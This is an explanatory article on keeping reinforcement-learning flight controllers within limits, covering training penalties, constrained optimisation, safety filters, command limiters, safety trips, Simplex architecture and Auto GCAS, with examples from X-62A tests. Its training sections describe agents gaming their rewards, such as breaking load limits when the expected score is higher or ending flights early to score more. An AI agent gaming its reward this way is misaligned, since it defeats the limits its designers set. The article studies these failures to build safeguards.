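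The team then tested Neuroflight, an existing controller for small quadrotor drones that had been trained in simulation. In simulation, it followed the pilot's commands with an average error of 7.3 degrees per second, compared with 11.4 for a conventional controller. In real flight, their errors were almost equal, at 5.2 and 5.0, but Neuroflight drew an average of 22.9 amps, compared with 8.1 for the conventional controller. Its rapid commands could overheat the motors or make the drone unflyable, and only a handful of the agents trained by the same method were fit to fly.

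Neuroflight, the learned controller, scored about 11 times as high as the conventional controller on a measure of rapid movement in the command signal. The score was this high in both simulation and flight, so the warning sign was already present in the simulator. But the simulated tests did not measure motor current, so the learned controller looked better when judged on tracking alone. *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Frameworks for Quadrotor Low-Level Control* (2025) reports that similar problems are common when developers move learned controllers onto real drones, and warns of overheating and mechanical failure.

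Unlike a quadrotor, a fighter has hydraulic actuators that move its tail, and on the F-16 a flight control system sits between the agent and those actuators. The more likely danger here is that rapid commands push the tail to its maximum speed. Swinging the tail smoothly through 10 degrees either side of centre once a second requires a peak speed of about 63 degrees a second, more than the maximum of 60 assumed earlier. When commands require more than the maximum speed, the tail lags behind them, and a late correction can push the aircraft further the wrong way. Smoothing the commands after training isn't a safe fix, because the network never learned to fly with the added delay. In Mysore and colleagues' simple problem, smoothing with one standard filter caused a complete loss of control.

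### Finding the fault in the logs

After the X-62A's first flights under agent control, DARPA reported "some differences compared to simulation-based results" but didn't describe them. To find the cause of such a difference, a test team needs to record both the agent's commands and the aircraft's response.

In their 4 g test, Singletary and colleagues plotted the load factor the pilot requested, the one their software commanded and the one the aircraft measured. The same plot would help engineers diagnose an agent. If the agent requests a load factor far above the cap in turn after turn, it probably trained without a penalty for exceeding the limit. The measured load factor alone would not show this, because the software holds it near 4 g. If the request stays below the cap but the measured value exceeds it, the more likely cause is an inaccurate model of the aircraft in the simulator. Engineers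 can check by replaying the recorded commands in the simulator. When the model is right, the simulated and measured curves match, even if both exceed the limit. Engineers can also easily see when the tail has reached its maximum speed, because its plotted position follows straight, sloping lines while the command changes abruptly.

A missing rule does not show up in any of these curves. The aircraft follows the agent's commands and stays within its structural limits, so the violation appears only in the altitude or in the distance to the other jet. To detect it, the team has to record both aircraft's positions and compare them with a written rule.

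Oscillating commands can also go unnoticed. Suppose an agent alternates between 3 g and 5 g commands 50 times a second, and the aircraft follows the simple delay model from the first section with a time constant of half a second. The load factor stays within about 0.02 g of a steady 4 g, so the flight looks smooth, but the average change from one command to the next is 2 g. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) uses this average alongside the frequency-based measure from the drone tests, and finds that the frequency-based measure detects small, rapid movements better.

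An agent penalised for exceeding 9 g in training can still exceed it in the real aircraft if the simulated aircraft never overshoots. The reward is still highest for the tightest permitted turn, so the agent learns to command just under 9 g. If the real aircraft overshoots by 4.6 per cent of the step, as in the earlier example, a sudden pull from 1 g peaks at about 9.4 g. This is one reason to start the penalty below the limit. *Enhanced Flight Envelope Protection* starts its angle-of-attack penalty at 90 per cent of the limit.

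## Training an agent to stay within limits and checking it in the simulator

A team can build limits into training in five main ways. It can clip the commands an agent may issue, subtract reward when the simulated aircraft breaks a limit, end the simulated flight when that happens, train the agent under an explicit constraint, or put a safety filter between the agent and the simulated aircraft. Only clipping and filtering can still enforce limits after training.

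### Clipped commands

The simplest method is to scale the network's output so that its largest value corresponds to the largest permitted command. In *Enhanced Flight Envelope Protection*, the learned system could correct the aircraft's pitch rate only by between −20 and 30 degrees a second. Such a range holds whatever the network learns, but it restricts the command and not the aircraft's motion. In a pull-up from level flight, the load factor is roughly

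n = 1 + Vq/g

where q is the pitch rate in radians per second, and V and g are speed and gravity as before. A pitch rate of 20 degrees a second produces about 5.4 g at 125 metres a second and 9.9 g at 250. The same clipped command respects a 9 g limit at the lower speed and breaks it at the higher one. *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) describes a simulated F-18 whose designers clipped the controls and still needed a separate rule for flights that left the envelope.

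### Why a penalty is only a price

A designer can also subtract reward for each moment beyond a limit. The load-factor penalty in *Enhanced Flight Envelope Protection* is the square of the fractional excess:

penalty = ((|n| − n_max)/n_max)²

With a 9 g limit, the penalty per time step is 0.01 at 9.9 g and about 0.11 at 12 g, before the designers multiply it by a weight. The agent also receives a reward of 0.1 per step for keeping the flight going, so with a weight of 1, the penalty for a 9.9 g pull is only a tenth of that reward. The formula also leaves out the sign of the load factor, so a push to −5 g brings no penalty, the same as a pull to 5 g, although aircraft and crews tolerate much less in the negative direction.

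Suppose an agent in a simulated dogfight earns 100 points for a kill and loses 20 for breaking the load limit. If a permitted 9 g turn gives a 60 per cent chance of a kill and an 11 g turn that breaks the limit gives 70 per cent, the expected scores are 60 and 50 points, so the agent stays within the limit. If the opponent is about to escape and the chances fall to 20 and 60 per cent, the expected scores are 20 and 40 points. The agent then breaks the limit because doing so has the higher expected score.

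A penalty of 200 points would rule out every deliberate violation in this example, since no kill earns that many points, but the agent could still gain by risking one. A turn with a 1 per cent risk of overshooting the limit incurs an average penalty of 2 points, so it increases the expected score whenever it raises the chance of a kill by more than 2 percentage points.

Very large penalties can also stop an agent from learning its task. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained an agent to fly a simulated quadrotor along a figure-eight that ran slightly outside its permitted area, so it could not follow the path closely without breaking the limits. The agent could earn up to 1 point per step. With no penalty for violations, it broke a limit in 83 per cent of training steps. A penalty of 0.1 reduced that to 67 per cent, but a penalty of 1 reduced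 it only to 75 per cent, and the agent failed to learn with any higher penalty.

### Ending the simulated flight

*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* reports that ending a simulated flight at a violation taught its drone too little. At first, each flight ended when the angle of attack passed 25 degrees. Many flights ended in stalls, and the agent did not learn to avoid them. The team then moved the end condition out to 60 degrees and added a penalty that started at a warning angle, since a wing needs some angle of attack to produce lift. The penalty reached 82 per cent of its full value halfway between the warning angle and the maximum. It was weighted so that the agent lost reward for a near-stall even while closing on its target.

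Ending a flight early can even earn an agent a higher score. If an agent loses 1 point per step and a full flight lasts 200 steps, it loses 10 points by crashing after 10 steps, compared with 200 by flying safely to the end. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, avoided this in one task by adding 5 points to the reward at every step, which made most rewards positive.

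Stopping the flight at a recoverable violation also denies the agent practice at recovering. The designers of the F-16 protection system allowed some practice by ending a simulated flight only when two of the three protected quantities had been over their limits for two seconds, or when any one was 50 per cent over. The simulator then subtracted 400 or 600 points. For a 9 g limit, 50 per cent over is 13.5 g, the ultimate load factor in the earlier example. This end condition is a reasonable way to stop hopeless flights, but it is too loose to mark the edge of safe flying.

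### Training under a constraint

Constrained optimisation gives the limit its own account, separate from the reward. As *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, the designer defines a cost for unwanted behaviour, such as time spent above a load limit, and a budget d. Training then looks for the policy π that solves

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

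J is the expected total reward and J_C the expected total cost, both with later steps discounted. A common way to solve this is to turn it into a single objective, known as the Lagrangian form:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ again sets the penalty for each second above the load limit, but training adjusts it automatically. Suppose the agent is allowed an average of 0.1 seconds above the limit per flight, and it averages 0.5. Training raises λ, and the agent changes its flying to avoid the larger penalty. Once the average falls below 0.1, training lowers λ.

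Because λ responds to violations that have already happened, it can rise too far, fall too far and keep oscillating. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats updating λ as a control problem and reports smaller oscillations, so far only in simulation.

The budget also applies to an average across flights. If 99 flights never exceed the load limit and the hundredth spends ten seconds above it, the average is 0.1 seconds and the agent has met its budget, even though that flight could have destroyed the aircraft. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) objects to constrained training in general because it can permit such rare catastrophic failures. The method is better suited to damage that accumulates, such as fatigue, than to limits that an aircraft must never cross.

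### A filter inside the training loop

If the team runs a safety filter during training, the agent can try any command and the simulated aircraft stays safe. Oh and colleagues proved that the filter need not hold the agent back, although engineers have often assumed that it does. Their proof is for a perfect filter, which steps in only when a command would take the system out of the largest set of states from which it can stay safe. An agent that learns to do as well as possible with such a filter, and then operates with the same filter, gets as much reward as the best agent that never breaks a limit.

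The proof holds only if every training run starts in a safe state, the system behaves the same way in training and in use, and the perfect filter exists. In the team's tests on a simulated car, a filter that checked each action by simulating a fallback manoeuvre allowed no violations across five training runs per task. A filter based on a neural network's estimate of safety allowed some, though fewer than occurred with two methods that used no filter. The car had an easy fallback because it could always stop. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so its designers have to find another condition in which it can remain safe. The exact method for computing the largest safe set also becomes impractical beyond six variables, and it takes twelve to describe an aircraft's position, velocity, attitude and rotation.

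An agent trained behind a filter may never learn where the limits are. If it commands 12 g in every turn and the filter always reduces this to 9 g, the turn goes well and training does not teach the agent to command less. The usual remedy is to penalise each correction in proportion to its size. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested this with their simulated quadrotor and scored each agent out of 250, first with the filter on and then with it off.

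| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, correction penalty 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, correction penalty 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, correction penalty 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, correction penalty 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

Agents trained with a weak penalty flew well with the filter on but could barely fly with it off. A penalty of 10 removed the difference in average score but slightly reduced performance. Even then, scores varied far more without the filter, and every group of agents broke limits once it was off. So a score that stays the same when the filter is turned off doesn't show that an agent has learned to be safe by itself. The filter also made each training step about five times slower, although the agents needed fewer steps to learn.

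Agents don't always become dependent on run-time assurance. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, with and without several kinds of run-time assurance, and concluded that dependence develops "sometimes". In one set of two-dimensional docking tests, agents trained without a penalty for interventions succeeded 92 per cent of the time with protection and 34 per cent without it. For agents trained with a penalty, the figures were 73 and 46 per cent. In the three-dimensional version, agents trained with the penalty did about equally well with and without protection, at 89 and 92 per cent. The pendulum agents showed no dependence even without a penalty. Their results suggest that *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, an Air Force Research Laboratory summary by Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025), goes too far in stating that agents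 will become dependent unless interventions are penalised. Agents trained in the same way also differed according to the random numbers used in training, so a team has to test the particular network it intends to fly.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) reports that the filter made fewer corrections as training went on in a test with a drifting car.

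Experiments have given conflicting results on whether a filter helps in training. Hamilton's team found that agents trained with a plain penalty for violations were consistently among the best when later run without a filter. *Learning When to Act* (2026) reports the opposite for agents that choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one. Removing the protective layer and its penalty tripled one measure of how far a simulated quadrotor strayed from its target, and reward alone did not make up for the loss. None of these tasks closely resembles a dogfight. For a fighter that will always fly with a filter, it is sensible to train with the same filter, penalise corrections, and measure the agent with the filter on and off. Measuring with it off indicates how much harm the agent could do if the filter failed.

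### Preparing for an aircraft that differs from the model

All five methods teach or protect the agent on a simulated aircraft, and the real one will respond differently. Domain randomisation deals with this by changing the simulated aircraft from one flight to the next, so that the agent has to cope with a range of them. *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added noise to every sensor, steady winds of 3 to 5 metres a second from any direction, gusts, and a delay of up to 0.04 seconds in the controls. It also varied the aerodynamic coefficients, the numbers that relate the airflow to the forces on the aircraft.

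This reduces the agent's performance. In the earlier overshoot example, the limit is 9 g and the aircraft pulls suddenly from 1 g. If the aircraft always overshoots by 4.6 per cent of the step, the agent can command about 8.6 g. If some simulated aircraft overshoot by 9.5 per cent, it has to keep to about 8.3 g on all of them, because it can't identify in advance which one it is flying. *One Net to Rule Them All* (2025) measured this effect on real racing drones. Performance improved as the team cut the randomisation from 30 to 10 per cent, but with none, the drone no longer flew through the gates.

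A second program can instead choose the disturbances that most degrade the agent's performance. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) reports that a controller trained this way could track its path better, and with less control effort, than one trained on random variations. The controller had not yet been flown.

Randomisation helps only if the real aircraft lies inside the range, so teams first calibrate the simulator with flight data. The developers of the interceptor drone flew it three times to measure its aerodynamics. The first flight, which used the autopilot's estimate of angle of attack, gave an estimate of 1.34 for the rate at which lift rises with that angle. The other two used a small vane to measure the angle directly and gave 3.11 and 2.85. Had the team trusted the first figure and varied it by 30 per cent,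 the highest value in training would have been about 1.75, well below both later measurements. The flights also reached angles of attack of only about 25 degrees. Calibration data tend to run out near the limits because test pilots avoid going past them.

A smoothness penalty discourages rapid oscillation by subtracting points when the agent changes its commands. The interceptor's penalty grew with the square of each change. The agent lost 0.25 points before weighting for swinging the rudder command from one extreme to the other in a single step, but only 0.0025 for a swing a tenth as large, so small, fast movements were barely penalized. The trained agent still oscillated its rudder heavily, both in the simulator and in flight, and the real drone yawed visibly from side to side. Earlier versions, trained with a weaker angle-of-attack penalty, had instead moved the elevator back and forth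 to its limits. The stricter angle-of-attack penalty had apparently shifted the oscillation to the rudder, which it didn't cover. A stronger smoothness penalty might have removed the oscillation, but an agent that avoids abrupt commands may also be slow to correct when it needs to act sharply.

*MonoRace* (2026) describes a racing drone whose developers used all three remedies. They fitted their model to data from high-speed flights, chose the amount of randomisation to balance robustness and speed, and penalised on-off control.

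### A requirement with a clock in it

Some requirements concern time as well as size, such as reaching a commanded speed and staying close to it. Signal temporal logic expresses them as formulas that a program can check. Beirami and Islam (2026), in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, used one for an agent that controlled the throttle of a simulated F-16. Over the last W seconds of a 60-second run, the airspeed V always had to satisfy

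|V − V_c|/V_c ≤ τ

where V_c is the commanded speed and τ the tolerance. The logic also yields a signed margin. If the tolerance is 5 per cent and the largest error in the window is 1 per cent, the margin is 0.04, and a negative margin means a violation.

A separate shield enforced this formula during the run, and the agent's reward did not include it. The shield used conformal prediction, a method that turns a model's past errors into a range for its next prediction. The team fitted a simple model that predicted the airspeed a tenth of a second ahead. It then measured the model's errors on other simulated data and widened each prediction into a range that should contain the true speed at least 70 per cent of the time. The shield looked 0.6 seconds ahead and chose a throttle setting that would meet the requirement even at the worst speed in the range. If no setting could, it chose the one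 that came closest. For comparison, the team also tested the agent alone and with a simpler shield that only limited how fast the throttle could move.

The team trained the agent once and then made the test harder in stages, with 20 runs per entry. The hardest stage combined a different aerodynamic model, a throttle cap, sensor noise, delay and a sudden change in the commanded speed.

| Test | Tolerance and window | Agent alone | Throttle-rate limit | Conformal shield |
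|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 5%, 10 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mild | 4%, 8 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Moderate | 3%, 6 s | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Strong | 2%, 5 s | 60% | 75% | 95% |

In the hardest test, the conformal shield met the requirement in 19 runs out of 20, the rate limit in 15 and the agent alone in 12. The conformal shield's gain over the agent alone is unlikely to be luck, but with so few runs, its lead over the rate limit could be. The tolerance also tightened as the disturbances grew, so the results don't separate the effects of the two changes. The conformal shield slowed the aircraft's response. When the commanded speed dropped from 500 to 450 feet a second, the aircraft settled in 2.3 seconds with the agent alone and 6.3 seconds with the shield.

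The study barely tested the flight envelope. Its simulation calculated only airspeed and engine power and held everything else at its value for straight and level flight, so load factor and angle of attack never changed. The requirement did not apply to the first 50 seconds or more of each run, whereas a load limit has to hold throughout. The 70 per cent coverage also depends on new prediction errors resembling those in the calibration data, which came from undisturbed flight. The useful idea for a fighter is the signed margin, which a team can calculate for any limit and any run.

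### Have Remy

In 2025, students at the Air Force Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works division to find out whether agents trained in simple simulations could fly the X-62A. The project, Have Remy, had the agents evade simulated missiles. According to Aerospace America, Lockheed Martin began with dozens of agents and trained them in simplified missile scenarios with randomised conditions. 1st Lt. James Wang, a flight test engineer on the project, said the hope was that the real aircraft's behaviour would fall within the variations the agents had met. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports that training took hours and covered billions of simulated missions.

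The best agents moved from low-fidelity to medium-fidelity and then high-fidelity simulations. In the high-fidelity simulator, the students sat in a cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they expected to experience in the air. They then chose at least five agents for about six flights that autumn. The crew loaded the agents onto a tablet connected to the X-62A, took off by hand, selected a scenario and an agent, and pressed "go". Each run ended when the agent dodged the missile, was hit or exceeded a safety parameter, and the crew took over.

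The agents mostly did what the crews expected, such as rolling upside down and pulling, or weaving. On one flight with Wang on board, an agent that wanted to go left banked right and pushed. Pushing reversed the direction of the wing's lift, so the jet turned left, lifting its occupants out of their seats, and then dived. A human pilot would normally bank left and pull, which is more comfortable and usually turns the aircraft harder. On the figures in the 2001 briefing, the X-62A's test system allowed 6.8 g in a pull but only 2.44 g in a push, so a push could provide little more than a third of the turning force. Wang didn't describe the manoeuvre as a violation, and it may have been well inside every limit. If so, a simulator check that counted only violations would have passed it, even though a crew might want to know about it beforehand.

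Wang, Capt. Young Wu (a fighter pilot on the project) and a Lockheed Martin manager told Aerospace America that they wanted to know whether their method produced agents that could move from simulation to flight, and they agreed that it did. They weren't trying to show that the agents could avoid every missile, which was impossible in some scenarios. OJ Sanchez, the head of Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works, went further, saying in Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) that the aircraft had responded in a way that would "keep the pilot alive". The missile existed only in software, so the flights were much stronger evidence about control of the aircraft than about survival in combat.

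The company reports more than 100 test points, and says that its engineers could recreate the agents' flight behaviour in simulation and send updates to the aircraft within hours. The Aviationist says it is unclear whether the project repeatedly retrained and reflew its agents or went through the stages once. This matters because the test points come to about 20 for each of the five agents, and fewer for each version if the software changed between flights. Neither Lockheed Martin nor Aerospace America gives the number of runs that ended because an agent exceeded a safety parameter, which would best show how well the agents had learned their limits. The same partners later flew the X-62A's live-target interceptions, which Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) announced in August 2026.

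### What a simulator check should report

Teams test agents in simulation partly because they can't yet prove that a large network will obey its limits. The Defense Department acknowledged this about the ACE dogfights when it described, in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests*, new ways to train and test agents for compliance with flight-envelope protection "in advance of formal verification methods". Shield AI, one of the companies involved, says in *Autonomy for the World* that "near-zero safety violations" were a top priority. To judge such a claim, a reader needs the number of violations, the number of runs and the exact limit.

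If an agent completes N independent runs without a violation, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 3/N, at 95 per cent confidence. That is about one violation in 33 runs after 100 clean runs, and one in 3,300 after 10,000. These figures apply only to the simulated aircraft and the mix of conditions in the test.

A violation rate counts a peak of 6.9 g the same as one of 9 g, so the report should also give the worst margin for each limit. An average margin is a poor substitute because it can hide failures. In the hardest F-16 throttle test, the agent alone had a positive average margin of 0.006 but failed in 8 of 20 runs. The worst margin also shows how close the successful runs came to failing.

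Random runs can miss a failure that needs a rare combination of conditions. Suppose an agent breaks its load limit only when a strong gust, a long delay and a heavy fuel load coincide, and each occurs independently in one run in 20. All three occur together in one run in 8,000, so a test of 1,000 random runs has an 88 per cent chance of missing the problem. A search program can look for such failures directly. It starts with the runs that came closest to a limit, changes the gusts, delays, weights or opponent's moves, and keeps the changes that shrink the margin. The number of failures it finds isn't an estimate of how often they would occur, so the test report should list them separately from failures in the random runs.

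The test conditions should also go beyond those used in training. The interceptor drone had trained mainly on chases from behind. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* reports more than 60,000 simulated engagements with the agent and two conventional controllers, along with the causes of the failures. The agent caught 83 per cent of targets from behind but only 47 per cent when it approached at 45 degrees. When engagements began 150 to 200 metres from the target, a few ended in loss of control. At longer ranges, the tracking software could produce distance estimates far outside those the agent had seen in training, and the agent responded erratically. The success rate in those engagements was still 82 per cent, which on its own would not have revealed the loss of control.

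## Command limiters and automatic disengagement

An agent that has completed thousands of simulated flights can still issue a bad command in a real one. Test teams therefore add safeguards that work the same way regardless of what the agent has learned. The simplest are a command limiter, which acts on the agent's commands, and a safety trip, which responds to the aircraft's measured state.

### Clipping a command

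A command limiter does one line of arithmetic each time a command arrives:

u_out = min(max(u, u_min), u_max)

With limits of 0.2 and 4 g, a limiter changes a 7 g command to 4 g and a −1 g command to 0.2 g, and leaves a 3 g command unchanged. The calculation uses no past or predicted values, so engineers can check it completely. Singletary and colleagues flew these limits on the X-62A, partly to keep hard pulls from setting off the jet's safety trips. A limiter can therefore save test time as well as protect the crew.

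A limiter controls only the command, so a gust can still raise the load factor when the agent has commanded nothing. Separate caps can also let through a dangerous combination of commands. *Loss of Control Prevention of an Agile Aircraft* (2024) describes simulations in which an aircraft received sudden commands for angle of attack and roll rate together, at speeds from Mach 0.6 to Mach 1. A limiter that adjusted the permitted commands during the manoeuvre allowed harder manoeuvres than one with scheduled limits, but the aircraft still lost control in some combinations. The method did not account for the effect of air pressure at different speeds or the tendency of a fast roll to swing the nose, and both were probably among the causes. A safeguard has to monitor the aircraft itself to catch such cases.

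### What happens in a safety trip

A trip system compares each measured value with its limit many times a second. When a value reaches its limit, the system disconnects the agent so that the agent's commands no longer move the control surfaces, then steadies the aircraft and hands it to a pilot or a backup controller. On the X-62A, the safety pilot takes over. The XQ-58A is uncrewed, so its backup has to be software or an operator on the ground.

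Bill Gray, who flew as a safety pilot in DARPA's dogfighting programme, told The Air Current that a trip can be "disconcerting" and that "you have to almost take a breath for a second" before things improve. The delay occurs because the load factor takes time to fall. Suppose a trip occurs at 6.8 g, the backup commands 1 g, and the load factor follows the simple delay model from the first section with a time constant of half a second. The load factor then takes about 0.9 seconds to fall below 2 g. In a 30-degree dive at 250 metres a second, the jet descends about another 110 metres in that time. A safety pilot who expects an instant recovery may think the trip has failed and make an abrupt, unnecessary correction.

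### Inside the X-62A

The X-62A has two cockpits. According to Thurling and Landers, the "customer" sits in front, with little responsibility for flying the F-16, and the pilot in command sits behind with all the primary controls. The Secretary of the Air Force sat in front on a test flight in May 2024, with the safety pilot behind him. DVIDS (2024), the US military's media service, reports that neither touched the controls. Hobbs and colleagues instead planned to put the safety pilot in front for their formation test, where keeping the other jet in sight mattered.

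An agent's command passes through several layers of computing before it moves a control surface. The agent connects through Lockheed Martin's System for Autonomous Control of the Simulation (SACS), which sends it the aircraft's state and converts its commands into a form that the jet's test computers accept. Airforce Technology reports that SACS is linked to a mission computer that engineers have nicknamed the Einstein box, whose open architecture makes it easier to install other developers' software. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that the team put an outside supplier's agent on the jet's open-architecture computer in the April 2026 safety-rule tests.

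SACS passes the commands to the simulation computers of the jet's variable-stability system. In 2001 there were two of these computers, each with a 233-megahertz Pentium processor. They sent five actuator commands to the F-16's production flight control computer, which moved the surfaces. The arrangement is the same on the newer hardware. According to Calspan (2022), the company that supports the aircraft, the updated simulation software runs alongside the original flight control computer rather than replacing it. Either the safety pilot or the aircraft can disengage the simulation software.

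Thurling and Landers' diagram suggests that the simulation computers' commands replace the F-16's own control laws while the test system is engaged. If so, the F-16's production limiter returns only after disengagement, and until then the jet relies on its trips, which would have to act well before 9 g.

The throttle needs a separate safeguard because the thrust could change suddenly if the lever and the engine don't match at the handover. FlightGlobal lists automatic throttle tracking among the rear cockpit's equipment. This presumably keeps the safety pilot's lever matched to the test system's setting.

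The Air Force proved the trip system, which has more than 200 limits, in the late 1990s and kept it for the AI flights. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program*, credits the aircraft with "30 years of demonstrated onboard safety protections". A count of trips, with the worst value reached after each one, would be better evidence of how well the system works than its long record.

### Why the agents could change so quickly

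Thurling and Landers' briefing classes the simulation computers as not critical to flight safety, although they command the control surfaces. The classification makes sense because automatic monitors and the pilot can disconnect the computers, leaving a normal F-16. The classification also let engineers reprogram the computers and have the jet ready to fly in less than an hour.

The same separation let teams fly agents that nobody had proved safe. In December 2022, the X-62A carried dogfighting agents from DARPA's programme and long-range combat agents from an AFRL programme. AFRL reports that engineers switched between them in minutes, and that the long-range team could fly an agent, update it using the flight data and fly the new version within hours. An official from that team said the design of the safety trips was the key. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on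 X-62 VISTA* (2026) describes a similar pace in the Have Remy project.

This would not have been possible if the trips had depended on the agents. If the monitor had used an agent's own estimate of the angle of attack, for example, any change to the agent could have changed when the trip acted, and the team would have had to test the safeguard again.

A monitor with separate software can still fail if it shares a sensor with the agent. If both read the same faulty angle-of-attack sensor, the agent can fly too close to a stall while the monitor registers a safe value. The 2001 aircraft had duplicate accelerometers and rate sensors for the simulation system and four sets of the F-16's own rate sensors. Such duplicates help if the trip system compares their readings and disengages when they disagree.

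A new agent may also approach a limit faster than the pilots and programs that flew the jet when the disengagement trips were validated. This could leave less time for recovery, even if the monitor works exactly as before. A team can check this by comparing how fast each monitored value rises under the new agent with the fastest rise in earlier tests.

Gray called the agents "completely unproven robots", but the tests' "low risk" rating covers the agent, the trips and the safety pilot together. A poorly trained agent could receive the same rating as a good one if the trips and the pilot could recover from anything it did.

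### The Simplex architecture

Engineers call this arrangement Simplex. It has an untrusted controller, a trusted backup and a rule for switching between them. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, used a computer program that checks proofs to establish when it keeps a system safe. Three conditions have to hold:

- The flight starts in a safe state, and either the monitor's rule permits the untrusted controller to fly or the backup can already keep the aircraft safe.
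- While the untrusted controller flies, the aircraft stays safe, and whenever the monitor's rule stops permitting it, the backup can still recover.
- Once the backup takes over, it keeps the aircraft safe for as long as it flies.

The second condition is the hardest to meet, because the monitor checks only at intervals and the aircraft can move a long way between checks. One of the team's examples has two drones flying towards each other, as they might between tall buildings. The backup moves one of them sideways. The untrusted controller may fly only while the distance between them is more than

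D + 2V_max(τ + √(2D/A))

D is the required separation, V_max the highest speed of either drone, A the sideways acceleration and τ the longest time between checks. The square root is the time needed to move a distance D sideways, and 2V_max is the highest speed at which the drones can approach each other.

The sideways move takes four seconds for a separation of 20 metres and a sideways acceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared. At a top speed of 15 metres a second, the backup must take over at 143 metres if checks run every tenth of a second, or at 170 metres if they run once a second.

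The formula includes only the top speed, not how the untrusted controller makes decisions, so the proof holds for any agent that cannot exceed that speed. When the X-62A teams changed agents between flights, they likewise relied on safeguards that did not depend on how the agent worked.

The X-62A is harder to cover with such a proof because its backup includes a person. Hobbs and colleagues list the safety pilot as one of three run-time safeguards and the only nondeterministic one, meaning that the pilot may not always respond the same way to the same situation. A team cannot prove that a pilot will always take over, though it can measure how quickly pilots do so.

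### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The best-known example of this idea in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control from a fighter's human pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, causes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*.

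The system combines the aircraft's GPS position with a digital terrain map. According to Skoog's NASA slides, *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration*, it senses the aircraft's state, predicts the path of an escape manoeuvre, builds a simplified profile of the terrain ahead, and compares the path with that profile, allowing for error. If the escape path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls 5 g.

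The comparison uses the aircraft's escape path, not its current path. If a pilot is diving steeply toward the ground but still has plenty of room to pull out, the system does not intervene. It acts when the room for recovery is almost gone, which is the most direct form of the Simplex condition. The pilot can override the system.

In one case, a student with the Arizona Air National Guard lost consciousness during a high-speed manoeuvre. The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) began to roll the F-16 upright and pull it out of its dive. The student then regained consciousness and helped the recovery by pulling harder. According to the U.S. Air Force, a squadron commander said at a later meeting at Edwards that Auto GCAS could have saved a test pilot and a photographer who died in a 2001 crash, but their jet did not have it.

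The system entered service on F-16s in 2014 and on F-35s in 2019. By July 2020, AFRL had credited it with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. The total has since reached at least 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, according to the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli business, who was announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). The US Navy is also about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers (Aviation Week, 2026).

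These saves are strong evidence that an automatic takeover can work in everyday flying, but calculating the system's failure rate would also require the number of equipped aircraft that hit the ground anyway. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of such F-16 crashes, but this figure describes its capability and is not a count from service.

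The system's record also applies only partly to agents, because a human pilot rarely needs it, while an agent with a poor sense of the ground might trigger it on every flight. It also doesn't prevent collisions between aircraft, which account for about 24 per cent of F-16 losses. AFRL developed a combined system to prevent collisions with both the ground and other aircraft, and flew it successfully in 2017, but the aircraft still lacked a suitable data link for exchanging their positions.

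### Whether the agent gets control back

After a takeover, an unlatched safeguard returns control automatically, while a latched one keeps the agent disconnected until someone resets it. Auto GCAS is unlatched because a pilot needs control back once the aircraft is clear of the ground. A trip on the X-62A works as a latch, since the agent stays off until the crew engages it again.

Returning control to the agent too soon can make the aircraft switch back and forth between the agent and the backup. Suppose the agent keeps commanding 8 g, the backup commands 1 g, and the monitor switches between them at 6.8 g. If the monitor checks 50 times a second and the load factor responds with a time constant of half a second, control switches more than 15 times a second. The usual remedy is to set a lower threshold for returning control. If the agent has to wait until the load factor falls to 4 g, control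 switches about twice a second. But the load factor then swings between 4 and 6.8 g roughly once a second, which would be very uncomfortable for the crew and add to fatigue damage in the airframe. The cycle ends only if the agent's commands change or a latch keeps the backup in control.

Slagel and colleagues' proof for the unlatched design therefore also requires that the monitor's rule permit the agent to fly again at the moment the backup gives up control. They give a separate proof rule for showing that the backup can restore that permission.

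If a violent pull makes the safety pilot lose consciousness and then causes a trip, the latch leaves the jet with a backup who can't fly it. The steadying phase gives the pilot some time to recover, and Auto GCAS would add protection on a jet that has it.

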